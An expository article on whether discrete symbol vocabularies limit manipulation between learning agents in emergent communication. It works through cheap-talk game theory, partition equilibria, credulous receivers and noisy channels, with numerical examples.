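# Whether Discrete Symbols Prevent Manipulation in Emergent Communication

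## Background: signals, conflicting interests and two kinds of message

In emergent communication, a branch of artificial-intelligence research, researchers give learning agents a channel for messages but no language. The messages mean nothing at first and gain meaning only as the agents discover which ones lead to reward. Most researchers give the agents a common goal. A survey of the field, *Emergent Language* (2024), counts only a few publications in which agents have individual rewards alongside shared ones, and only one in which they compete with no common goal.

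When two agents have different goals, a signal can harm either of them. The sender may steer the receiver into a bad choice, or the receiver may learn something the sender had reason to hide. Designers can let the agents send real numbers or restrict them to a fixed set of symbols, and there is a plausible argument that the restriction should limit such exploitation.

*Cheap Talk*, by the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), illustrates the core idea with a job applicant, Sally, who wants an employer, Rayco, to think she is somewhat more able than she is. If her true ability is t, she would most like Rayco to believe t + b. Subtracting c from every claim does not help Rayco, because Sally then claims t + b + c. But if Rayco only ever believes one of a few things about her, even the smallest exaggeration available may be too large for her to want, because it would put her in a job she cannot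 do.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, illustrates this with a small grid of numbers. Suppose ability can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With b = 3/16, an applicant with ability 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because Rayco's belief is then 1/16 away from the one she wants instead of 3/16. With b = 1/16, the same lie would put Rayco's belief 3/16 too high. She does better to tell the truth, because she can't exaggerate by less than 1/4.

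The argument has a gap, though, because neither example involves a designer who restricts the vocabulary. In Wolitzky's grid the facts themselves are discrete, and in Farrell and Rabin's case the coarseness arises in an equilibrium between people who can use all of English. Whether an imposed vocabulary has the same effect remains an open question.

### The sender-receiver game

Signaling is usually studied with the sender-receiver game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book on convention. The sender observes a fact about the world, the state θ, and chooses a message m. The receiver sees m but not θ and takes an action a. The payoffs, u_S(a, θ) for the sender and u_R(a, θ) for the receiver, depend only on the action and the state, so the message affects them only through the receiver's action.

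Economists call such messages cheap talk. According to Farrell and Rabin, sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the listener cannot verify them.

Their simplest case shows that such talk can still convey information. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and Sally's ability is high or low with equal probability. If it is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally and 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to Sally and 3 to Rayco. A mismatch gives both of them nothing. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, it does best by always offering the undemanding job, which yields an average of 1.5 for Rayco and 0.5 for Sally. These averages are the no-communication baseline. If Sally reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her, they rise to 2 for Rayco and 1.5 for Sally. She has no reason to lie, because she also gets nothing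 from a mismatch.

This doesn't depend on which words Sally uses. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco understood the code. It is also an equilibrium for Rayco to ignore everything she says and for Sally, knowing this, to make noises unrelated to her ability. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. People avoid it by starting from the usual meanings of words and then asking whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

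Artificial agents start with no established meanings for their messages. *Learning Translations* (2024) describes the resulting chicken-and-egg problem: the sender gains nothing from a message until a receiver knows how to use it, and the receiver has nothing to learn from until the messages vary with the state. Chance can solve this problem. Suppose an untrained sender happens to emit symbol 7 slightly more often when ability is high. A receiver that tries the demanding job after symbol 7 then does slightly better than before and drifts towards that response. The sender is now rewarded for sending symbol 7 when ability is high, which strengthens the association. Another pair of agents might settle on symbol 3, so a code has meaning only for the two agents that learned it together.

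### Two channels

In a discrete channel, each message is a symbol, or a string of symbols, from a finite vocabulary V of size |V|. The sender is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each symbol. With four symbols, it might output 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The receiver sees only one symbol, drawn at random with these probabilities.

In a continuous channel, each message is a real number or a vector of real numbers. The sender's network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, say 0.4 and 0.1, and the message is a random draw from that curve, perhaps 0.43. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of the two channels, because it uses both a discrete and a continuous sender in the same game of partly conflicting interests.

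Both senders choose messages with some randomness, because a sender that always gave the same message in the same state would never find out what the others lead to. But randomness also makes the message less precise, and both senders can learn how much of it to keep. The discrete sender reduces it by concentrating its probabilities on one symbol, and the continuous sender does so by narrowing its curve.

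### Two ways to train a sender

One method uses reward alone. The sender emits a message, the receiver acts, and the sender gets a payoff. The learning rule REINFORCE then makes that message more likely in that state if the payoff was high, and less likely if it was low. In symbols, the rule changes the sender's weights w by

Δw = α (R − R̄) ∇ log p(m | θ),

where α is a small step size, R the payoff, R̄ a running average of past payoffs, and p(m | θ) the probability (for a real number, the probability density) that the sender gave to the message it sent. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. The receiver appears nowhere in the formula. As Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, put it, each agent treats the other as part of its environment. The price is noise. One payoff reflects luck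 as well as the merit of the message, and *VQEL* (2025) mentions high variance and instability as the known weaknesses of the rule.

The other method passes gradients back through the receiver. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for agents with a common goal. During training they wired the output of one agent's network directly into the input of the other's, so that an error at the far end could travel back to the sender. For a sender with a loss L_S of its own, the chain rule gives

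dL_S/dw = (dL_S/da) · (da/dm) · (dm/dw).

The middle factor, da/dm, is how much the receiver's action would shift if the message changed slightly, and the training program computes it from the receiver's weights. A sender that learns from reward has to estimate this by trial and error, whereas gradient-passing gives it the exact value for every message it sends. A self-interested sender can use that value to find the message that moves the receiver furthest in its favour. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this an "unfair advantage" and avoided gradient-passing between competing agents.

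The receiver can also have the advantage. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in the original scheme, the sender's update comes from the receiver's error. This is harmless when their interests align, but when their interests conflict, it would train the sender to serve the receiver.

Whether gradients pass between agents does not depend only on whether messages are continuous. Lazaridou and Baroni come close to equating the two properties when they write that a continuous channel turns two agents into a single large network and gives each access to the other's internal states. This describes how researchers have mostly used such channels, but a sender of real numbers can also learn by REINFORCE, without that access. Gradients can also cross a discrete channel if Gumbel-Softmax is used to replace the sampled symbol with a smooth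 approximation during training. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) accordingly separates studies in which messages are discrete but gradients still flow between the agents from studies in which no gradients do.

### Communication and manipulation

The vocabulary for exploitation through signals comes from biology. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs defined animal communication as a sender acting on a receiver's senses so that the receiver's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage. In their encyclopedia entry *Communication* (2019), Billings and Blumstein object that this definition neglected the receiver's side, since natural selection acts on receivers too. Krebs and Dawkins had already corrected this in 1984, with an account in which the sender tries to manipulate the receiver while the receiver tries to read the sender's mind.

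Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, retells Krebs and Dawkins's example of a dog that bares its teeth. An opponent that notices the teeth can predict an attack and flee, which is mind-reading. Once opponents respond this way, a dog that is unable and unwilling to fight can scare them off by baring its teeth, which is manipulation. Krebs and Dawkins expected conflicting interests to produce an arms race between ever more extravagant signallers and ever more sceptical receivers. They expected shared interests to produce quiet signals that take little effort to make, which they called "conspiratorial whispers".

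Noukhovitch and colleagues adopted these ideas but used "manipulation" for exploitation in either direction and reserved "communication" for exchanges that benefit both agents. They cite the 1984 chapter for the mutual-benefit condition. In Billings and Blumstein's summary, however, that chapter bases communication on manipulation and mind-reading, and the requirement of a net benefit to both parties appears in a later textbook definition. Biologists still disagree about what "communication" means. A better reason for the condition than any definition is Smit's argument in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (2016) that a signalling system is stable only if both sides benefit, because otherwise selection favours a different response in whichever side loses.

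With learning agents, one can measure this condition. Manipulation is the transfer of information, true or false, that leaves one agent worse off than in the no-communication baseline. Sally and Rayco can illustrate both directions.

Suppose Rayco has learned to trust Sally's reports, and then the pay changes so that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. She now always claims high ability. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, she gets 2 every time, while Rayco averages 0.5 if it keeps believing her and 1.5 if it ignores her. A receiver that knows how messages relate to the facts can always ignore them, so a sender can keep its payoff below what it would get by ignoring them only while the receiver has not yet adjusted to the sender's behaviour.

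In another of Farrell and Rabin's cases, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If Rayco does not know and thinks the two equally likely, it does best to hire her as a well-paid manager, which is worth 3 to each of them. If Rayco finds out, it hires her for that one task at lower pay, and she gets 2 while Rayco gets 5. Sally would therefore prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Rabin point out that full disclosure can persist here only if the players' language lets her name either task but gives her no way to decline to answer. This counts against the argument for symbols, because the short vocabulary exposes the sender.

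A one-sided outcome is a weaker kind of unfairness than manipulation. One agent takes nearly all the benefit, whether or not the other falls below its baseline. If talk raised Rayco's average from 1.5 to 2 and Sally's only from 0.5 to 0.51, the outcome would be one-sided, but neither agent would have been manipulated.

### Three properties in one word

"Discrete" sounds like a single feature of a channel. It usually brings three along, and each could affect exploitation in its own way.

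The most obvious limit on discrete messages is their capacity. A single symbol from a vocabulary of 64 carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a sender with more than 64 states to report must use the same symbol for some of them. Strings can carry much more, since six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven allow 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, different messages. A real number has no such limit in principle, but in practice its capacity depends on how widely the sender spaces its means compared with the spread of its bell curve, and the sender learns both.

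Symbols also have no degrees of closeness. Symbol 17 is no closer to symbol 18 than to symbol 3, so the receiver has to learn a response to each one separately. The numbers 0.50 and 0.51 are close, and a neural network will normally respond to them in nearly the same way. The receiver can therefore apply what it learned from one message to others it has never seen, and the sender can alter a message slightly. However, a finite set of messages can have degrees of closeness too. In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) give their agents a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors, and replace the output of the sender's network with the closest entry. Some of these discrete entries lie near each other and others far apart.

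Finally, the two kinds of message pose different learning problems. Ordinary backpropagation, the method that trains most neural networks, cannot pass through the choice of a symbol, so designers need REINFORCE or an approximation such as Gumbel-Softmax. Even when both senders are trained with REINFORCE, the discrete sender adjusts a list of probabilities, while the continuous sender adjusts a mean and a spread.

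| What the sender emits and how it learns | Finite set of messages | Nearness between messages | Gradients reach the sender through the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol, by REINFORCE | Yes | No | No |
| A symbol, by Gumbel-Softmax | Yes | Only in the training approximation | Yes |
| A codebook entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A real number, by REINFORCE | No | Yes | No |
| A real number, by gradient-passing | No | Yes | Yes |

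Noukhovitch and colleagues changed the message from a discrete symbol to a real number and trained both senders with REINFORCE. Access to the receiver's internals therefore cannot explain any difference between the two channels. However, the number of possible messages, how close they are to one another and the quantities the sender had to learn all changed at once.

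## Equilibrium theory: how conflict of interest limits what is said

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender free to use any message will, in equilibrium, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. It reveals less the further its interests are from the receiver's. This result provides a baseline for judging what a fixed vocabulary changes.

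### The model

The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the sender's message can be any number, word or sentence. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)², so it wants its action a to match θ. The sender's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants the action to be higher than θ by the bias b. Both players know b.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) applies the model to a manufacturer. A regional manager knows how well local suppliers and crews would cope with a new product line, and headquarters decides how much capacity to build. Both want more capacity where conditions are good, but the manager gains from running a larger division and so always wants somewhat more than headquarters does.

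In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The receiver answers each message with the average of the states in which the sender sends it, because this minimises the expected squared error. The sender chooses the message that leads to the action closest to θ + b.

Full honesty fails this test for the same reason that Sally exaggerated to Rayco. With b = 0.05 and a true state of 0.40, the sender would report 0.45 to a receiver that believed every report. Because the states are not confined to a grid, the sender is tempted to exaggerate for any b above zero.

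Slightly vague reports fail too. Take any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, a lower one a₁ and a higher one a₂. The sender prefers a₁ only if its ideal action, θ + b, is no higher than the midpoint between them. Every state that leads to a₁ is therefore at most (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b. Since a₁ is an average of such states, it cannot exceed that value either:

a₁ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 − b, and therefore a₂ − a₁ ≥ 2b.

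The receiver's actions must be at least 2b apart, so only a finite number of them fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky proves a version of this for a much wider class of losses. With b = 0.05, at most eleven actions fit, and the true maximum is much lower.

### Deriving the intervals

The states that lead to a given action form an interval, because a sender with a higher θ always wants a higher action. An equilibrium therefore divides the line from 0 to 1 at cut points t₁, t₂ and so on, and the sender reveals only which interval contains θ. In this partition equilibrium, the receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval.

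To find the cuts, consider a sender whose state lies exactly on one, at tᵢ. It must be indifferent between the action for the interval below and the action for the interval above. If it strictly preferred the upper action, senders just below the cut would prefer it as well and would misreport. Its ideal action, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

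Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. High claims have to be vaguer than low ones because the sender is always tempted to move up. A long upper interval deters a sender just below the boundary from claiming it, because its midpoint is too far above what that sender wants.

If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

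2bN(N − 1) < 1.

Two intervals require b below 1/4, three require b below 1/12, and four require b below 1/24. Once b reaches 1/4, only the babbling equilibrium remains. The number of intervals grows slowly as the conflict shrinks. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and a bias one quarter as large, 0.0025, allows fourteen.

Anything that widens the conflict of interest can therefore leave the receiver unable to tell apart cases it could distinguish before. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) studies a firm that assesses an employee's potential before the employee reports on the circumstances of a project. A favourable assessment can make the employee keener on ambitious work than the manager is, so the manager may learn less about the project despite knowing more about the employee.

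With b = 0.05, three intervals pass the test (2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6) and four fail it (2 × 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 1.2). The three intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cuts are at 0.133 and 0.467. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) uses the same case and lists the receiver's three actions as 2/30, 9/30 and 22/30, or about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

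The sender at 0.40 would have exaggerated to a receiver that believed exact reports, but now it tells the truth. It prefers an action of 0.45. Reporting the middle interval leads to an action of 0.3, which is 0.15 too low, while reporting the top interval would lead to 0.733, which is 0.283 too high.

Jain and Roy give the receiver's average loss with N intervals as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The first term is what N equal intervals would cost, and the second is the extra cost of making them unequal. The game has three equilibria when b = 0.05:

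| Intervals | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

Crawford and Sobel's original proof that partition equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a correct proof of the same result.

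### Infinitely many messages, three meanings

The derivation does not limit the number of messages. If the channel carries real numbers, then in one version of the three-interval equilibrium the sender names a random number from the interval that contains the true value θ. When θ is 0.2, the sender might send 0.31 or 0.45, and the receiver responds to both with 0.3. The two numbers are synonyms, since the receiver learns nothing from the difference between them and the sender has no reason to prefer either.

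Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, allow an infinite set of messages and note that the sender needs only finitely many of them. The sender can also use all of them without changing the outcome, as in the example. The important quantity is the number of different actions the messages lead to, which the conflict of interest limits.

A continuous channel thus yields discrete meanings. In the example, a message conveys only about 1.4 bits on average, far less than the channel could carry. Three symbols support the same equilibrium outcomes as all the real numbers, so replacing real numbers with a vocabulary of three or more symbols does not change the theory's predictions. A vocabulary with fewer symbols than the equilibrium has intervals cannot support that equilibrium.

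This equivalence assumes that the receiver gets exactly the message the sender chose. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, add communication errors to the model. The equilibria still divide the states into intervals, but how much of the message space each interval uses now matters greatly. For example, if an error replaces the message with a random number between 0 and 1, it will seldom produce a meaning that covers only a small part of that range, so the receiver can trust that meaning more.

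Blume and colleagues find that, for almost every level of bias, a small enough amount of noise raises welfare. With the right amount, the players can reach the best payoff that any communication device could give them. This result is relevant to neural senders because their messages are partly random. Two real-valued senders could divide the states into the same intervals and still communicate differently if one spaces its messages more widely than the other.

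### Why listening does not hurt on average

In equilibrium, a biased sender cannot make the receiver worse off on average than if it had heard nothing. The receiver, like Rayco, can always ignore the message and choose 0.5, for an average loss of 0.0833. If it knows in which states the sender uses each message, it can choose the action with the lowest expected loss after that message. This loss is never higher than the expected loss from choosing 0.5 after the same message, so the average over all messages is at most 0.0833.

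The argument depends on correct inference, not on the sender's motives, so it covers even a sender that wants to harm the receiver. With squared losses, the receiver's gain equals the variance of the receiver's actions. In the three-interval equilibrium, this is 0.0674, the difference between 0.0833 and 0.0159.

The guarantee holds on average but can fail in a particular case. If the truth is 0.5, a receiver that ignores messages chooses 0.5 and loses nothing. A receiver that uses the message learns that the truth is in the top interval, chooses 0.733 and loses 0.054.

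The sender gains too. Expanding its expected loss gives

E[(a − θ − b)²] = E[(a − θ)²] − 2b E[a − θ] + b².

The middle term is zero because the receiver's action is correct on average after every message. The sender's average loss is therefore the receiver's average loss plus b² in every equilibrium. The sender gains nothing overall from exaggerating, since the average action is 0.5 with or without communication, but it does benefit when the action matches the state more closely.

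Each player's loss falls by 0.0674 when the players move from babbling to three intervals. Equilibrium in this game therefore rules out one-sided outcomes as well as manipulation. Manipulation in the strict sense requires a player that reasons badly, such as a credulous receiver, or one that has not yet adjusted to the other's behavior.

Once the sender knows the truth, though, it may prefer that the receiver ignore its message. Chen and colleagues point out that one type of sender always gets its favourite action from babbling. With b = 0.05, this is the sender at 0.45, which wants 0.5 but gets 0.3 under three intervals. Every sender between 0.35 and about 0.567, more than a fifth of all cases, would prefer babbling to the three intervals.

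The receiver's protection carries over to other games more reliably than the sender's. Wolitzky discusses senders that care only about the action, not the state. One example is a seller offering two goods to a buyer who will take at most one. Saying which good is better raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit. But a sender that always wants an action of 0.5 can, in equilibrium, reveal whether the truth is in the lower or upper half, because the receiver's responses, 0.25 and 0.75, are equally bad for the sender. The sender would have been better off babbling, so it is a victim of manipulation as defined here, even though both players reason correctly.

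Standard refinements do not exclude such equilibria, but Wolitzky doubts that they are reasonable, since they give the sender no "right to remain silent". They may also be fragile, because the sender reports truthfully only out of indifference. If it had even a slight private preference for one of the two actions, it would send whichever message led to that action, true or not.

### Which equilibrium to expect

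The theory does not by itself predict that the players will use all three intervals, because babbling and a division into two intervals are also equilibria. Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with three intervals. Chen and colleagues do not find this a compelling reason to expect that equilibrium, because the sender's preference may change after it learns the state.

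An equilibrium passes one proposed test, No Incentive to Separate, if the sender with the lowest possible state would not gain by proving its state. A claim to be the lowest type seems believable, because a sender that wants high actions has no wish to be mistaken for that type. With b = 0.05, the sender at 0 wants an action of 0.05. If it could prove its state, the receiver would choose 0. The receiver chooses 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two intervals, and both are further from 0.05 than 0 is, so the sender would rather prove its state. With three intervals the receiver chooses 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so only the equilibrium with three intervals passes.

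Chen and colleagues support the test by changing the game slightly. In one version, the sender may be honest and the receiver may be naive, each with a small probability. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. If higher states lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions, only equilibria that pass the test survive as these changes shrink to zero.

Gordon and colleagues reach the same equilibrium by having the players repeatedly adopt their best replies to each other's latest behaviour. They also require messages to have a shared order that both players respect. If the sender starts with cuts at 0.25 and 0.75, the receiver answers with the midpoint of each interval, and the sender's best reply is to move the cuts to about 0.263 and 0.638. The next exchange moves them to about 0.241 and 0.584. The cuts end up at 0.133 and 0.467 from any starting point.

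Gordon and colleagues show that if there are more messages than the equilibrium requires, the sender ends up using only the highest ones. With ten ordered messages and b = 0.05, the sender would use only the top three. An observer who knew only the literal order of the messages would see constant exaggeration, but the receiver would interpret every message correctly.

Both arguments rely heavily on the shared order of messages. Real numbers have an order that unrelated symbols lack, so the case for expecting an informative equilibrium is, if anything, stronger for a continuous channel. But two untrained networks may not treat larger numbers as higher claims, and they adjust by small, noisy steps instead of computing best replies, so simulations are needed to test whether they reach these equilibria.

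### Other kinds of state

The limit on the number of intervals comes partly from the assumption that the truth lies between 0 and 1. If the truth can be any real number, the receiver's actions must still be at least 2b apart, but there may be infinitely many of them.

Sarıtaş, Furrer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games*, study the exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times. Short waits are common and longer ones are steadily rarer, with no upper limit on their length. The number of possible intervals depends on the direction of the bias. If the average wait is one hour and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be nine minutes too high, there can be at most four intervals. If the sender wants it to be too high by half an hour or more, only babbling is possible. If the sender wants the estimate to be too low, there can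 be any number of intervals, including infinitely many.

The reason is the distance from each cut to the next action above it. If the sender exaggerates, this distance must be 2b longer than the distance to the action below. The distances therefore grow from one interval to the next, but they can never exceed the average wait of one hour, so the number of intervals is finite. If the sender understates, the distance to the action above must instead be 2b shorter. Short waits are more common than long ones within every interval, so the average is closer to the lower end. This offsets the 2b reduction at each cut, so the intervals can continue without end.

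In *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions*, Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a normal distribution, there is exactly one equilibrium for every finite number of intervals, whatever the bias. Equilibria with infinitely many intervals also exist. But the number of intervals is a poor measure of information here, so this result doesn't show that conflict of interest no longer limits what is said.

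If the sender wants an action one standard deviation higher than the receiver does, the average of the states above the highest cut must lie at least two standard deviations above that cut. When states follow a bell curve, this is possible only if the cut falls within the lowest 3 per cent of cases. The sender therefore does not distinguish among the other 97 per cent, however many intervals there are. It can credibly report extremely low values, because a sender who had seen a higher value would not want to claim them, but it conveys almost nothing about ordinary ones.

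For bell curves, exponential distributions and the rest of the family they study, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that more intervals are still better for both players. Their counterexample from outside the family shows that this does not hold for every distribution. The truth is 0 with probability 0.8, and 2, 4, 6 or 8 with probability 0.05 each, and the sender wants an action 0.9 below the truth. One equilibrium has two messages, which group the values as {0, 2} and {4, 6, 8}, and gives the receiver a mean squared error of 0.588. Another has three messages, which group them as {0, 2, 4}, {6} and {8}, and gives an error of 0.9. The extra message separates 6 from 8, but 4 is now grouped with the much more common 0, so the receiver's response is far too low when the truth is 4.

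Kazıklı and colleagues note that when the truth consists of several numbers, the meanings need not be discrete. Suppose a manager wants more capacity than headquarters does but agrees with it about the opening date. The manager has nothing to gain from misreporting the best date, so he or she can report it exactly while remaining vague about capacity. In such a game, a small vocabulary would lose information that both sides want to share.

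Heumann (2020), in *On the cardinality of the message space in sender–receiver games*, proves that with one sender, one receiver and finitely many possible states, every equilibrium payoff can be achieved with at most one more message than there are states. With ten states, eleven symbols are enough, and ten are enough for payoffs that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Because the result covers every equilibrium payoff, a vocabulary of eleven symbols preserves the bad outcomes as well as the good, including any in which the sender would rather have babbled. Heumann also shows that no such limit exists when two informed senders address the same receiver at once.

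## Theory of restricted vocabularies: what a limit on messages can and cannot do

With b = 0.05, the best equilibrium has only three intervals, so limiting the agents to four symbols does not restrict them. A limit would have an effect only if it allowed fewer than three symbols.

### Two symbols in place of three

With two symbols, the best the agents can do is the two-interval equilibrium, whose cut lies at ½ − 2b, which is 0.4 here.

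The receiver's average loss is now 0.0233, up from 0.0159 with three intervals. The sender's is 0.0258, up from 0.0184. Both losses rise by 0.0074, so the sender's still exceeds the receiver's by 0.0025, which is b².

That gap is the same in every equilibrium, however many messages the agents have. A limit on messages can therefore raise or lower both losses together, but it cannot make the division of the benefit fairer by shifting some from the sender to the receiver.

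The cost of the limit is also greatest where there is least conflict to guard against:

| Bias b | Intervals possible without a limit | Receiver's loss without a limit | Receiver's loss with two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0233 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0209 |
| 0.0025 | 14 | 0.0008 | 0.0208 |

At b = 0.1, the conflict of interest already limits the agents to two intervals, so a two-symbol vocabulary has no effect. At b = 0.0025, the agents want almost the same action, and a two-symbol limit makes the receiver's loss 25 times larger. Hertel and Smith (2012), in *Not so cheap talk*, consider the extreme case in which the two agents agree completely. The sender then uses every available message, and only the size of the vocabulary limits communication.

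### When the truth itself is discrete

Symbols have a much better case if the truth can take only certain values. Suppose it must be 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, and the receiver believes what it hears. An honest sender gets an action that is b too low for its taste, for a loss of b². If it claims one step too much, the action is Δ − b too high, for a loss of (Δ − b)². Bigger lies overshoot by more. Honesty is therefore stable as long as

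b ≤ Δ − b, or b ≤ Δ/2.

With steps of 0.25, the sender tells the truth for any bias up to 0.125. This is why the applicant in Wolitzky's example was honest with a bias of 1/16 but lied with a bias of 3/16. When the sender is truthful, the receiver learns the exact truth and loses nothing, even though the two agents disagree about what the receiver should do.

This protection comes from the truth being discrete. If the truth stays on the grid but the sender can send any real number, a receiver that knows the grid will read 0.30 as 0.25, because 0.30 is not a possible state. The sender gains nothing from the extra numbers, and honesty remains stable under the same condition.

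If the truth can instead be any number and only the messages lie on the grid, an honest sender reports the nearest grid point. When the truth is 0.34, that is 0.25, but the sender wants an action of 0.39, which is closer to 0.50. If the receiver will believe the report, the sender reports 0.50. Honest rounding is therefore not stable, even though the bias is well below Δ/2. A lie must still move the report by a whole step, but when the truth is just below the midpoint between two grid points, the higher point is almost as close to the truth as the lower one.

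### A receiver that takes messages literally

A receiver that knows how the sender uses its messages can correct for exaggeration, but a credulous receiver just takes the action the message names. Symbols might seem to give this receiver some protection by ruling out small exaggerations.

With b = 0.05 again and messages in steps of 0.25, the honest report changes at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Just below each of these points is a band of states, 0.05 wide, in which the sender prefers the next report up. The four bands together contain a fifth of all states, so the sender exaggerates by a whole step of 0.25 in a fifth of states and reports honestly in the rest. The average exaggeration is 0.25/5 = 0.05, the same as if the sender could add 0.05 to the truth in every state.

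The table compares this case with three others. The real-number scale extends slightly above 1 so that senders at the top can also exaggerate.

| Possible truths | Possible messages | Average exaggeration | Credulous receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.25 | Steps of 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Steps of 0.25 | Any real number | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Steps of 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0077 | 0.0052 |
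| Anything from 0 to 1 | Any real number | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |

Discrete messages protect the credulous receiver completely if the truth lies on the same grid as the messages, but they triple its loss if the truth is continuous. In that case they leave the average exaggeration unchanged and add a rounding error of 0.0052 to both agents' losses. With continuous truth, the receiver loses b² more than the sender, whether messages are discrete or continuous. In equilibrium the sender loses more, but there too the gap does not depend on the vocabulary.

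None of these receivers is manipulated in the strict sense, because each loses far less than the 0.0833 it would lose by ignoring the sender. With real-valued messages, a credulous receiver loses b², so ignoring the sender would be better only if the bias b exceeded about 0.29.

Economists have also studied populations in which only some receivers are credulous. In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) in which the sender reveals the truth completely if the truth has no upper limit. The sender's messages are inflated, but a receiver that understands the inflation can undo it.

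Suppose a share q of receivers is credulous and the rest subtract exactly what the sender added. The sender wants the average response to be b too high, so it adds b/q to the truth. With b = 0.05, it adds 0.1 if half the receivers are credulous and 0.5 if only a tenth are. The other receivers lose nothing in either case, but each credulous receiver's error grows as credulous receivers become rarer.

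Senders can inflate their messages this much only if the message scale extends far enough above the true values. A finite vocabulary with a highest symbol would restrain inflation, but so would a channel that carried real numbers between 0 and 1, so the restraint comes from the maximum rather than from discreteness. The maximum would also force all senders near the top to use the same message, and sophisticated receivers could no longer tell them apart.

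Ying Chen (2011) examines what happens when the sender may be honest or the receiver naive, each with a small probability. According to the summary in *Noisy talk*, which refers to a 2006 version, only one equilibrium then exists in which higher true values go with higher messages. If the probabilities are very small, this equilibrium is close to the most informative one in the ordinary model, so a few naive receivers do not greatly change the predictions for sophisticated ones. A finite vocabulary has a technical advantage here, because such an equilibrium may not exist when the messages form a continuum.

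### Errors in transmission

A noisy channel, unlike a small vocabulary, lets the sender choose from any number of messages, but some are garbled or lost on the way. *Noisy talk* traces the idea that noise can help communication to a 1991 example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which one player can write to another only by carrier pigeon, and half the pigeons get lost.

There are two possible states, and with reliable messages the players could not communicate at all. If messages instead travel by a pigeon that may get lost, the informed player writes in only one of the two states. If a pigeon arrives, the other player knows which state it is. If none arrives, the other player remains unsure, because the pigeon may have got lost or may never have set out. Both players do better than they could with reliable messages.

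Blume and colleagues give a numerical example with b = 0.1. When messages are reliable, the best equilibrium has two intervals with a cut at 0.3, and the receiver loses 0.0308 on average. If the channel instead replaces one message in 126 with a random number between 0 and 1, the sender can divide the truth into three intervals, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32. It reserves a single number for each of the two upper intervals and picks at random from all the other numbers for the lowest.

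The chance that an error lands on a reserved number is zero, so the receiver can trust those two messages completely and responds with the midpoints of their intervals, 0.18 and 0.66. Any other number could be an error, so the receiver responds to it with 0.1, well above 0.02, the midpoint of the lowest interval. This higher response makes the third interval possible because senders with very low states want an action somewhat above the truth.

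The receiver's average loss falls to 0.0300. The finer division alone would have reduced it to 0.0280, but the errors, and the receiver's inability to recognise them, cancel most of the gain. The sender gains as much as the receiver because the difference between their average losses remains b² with noise too. Noise also makes some communication possible for biases up to 1/2, twice the usual limit. But it does not always help. At b = 1/8, for example, no communication device could improve on the best equilibrium without noise.

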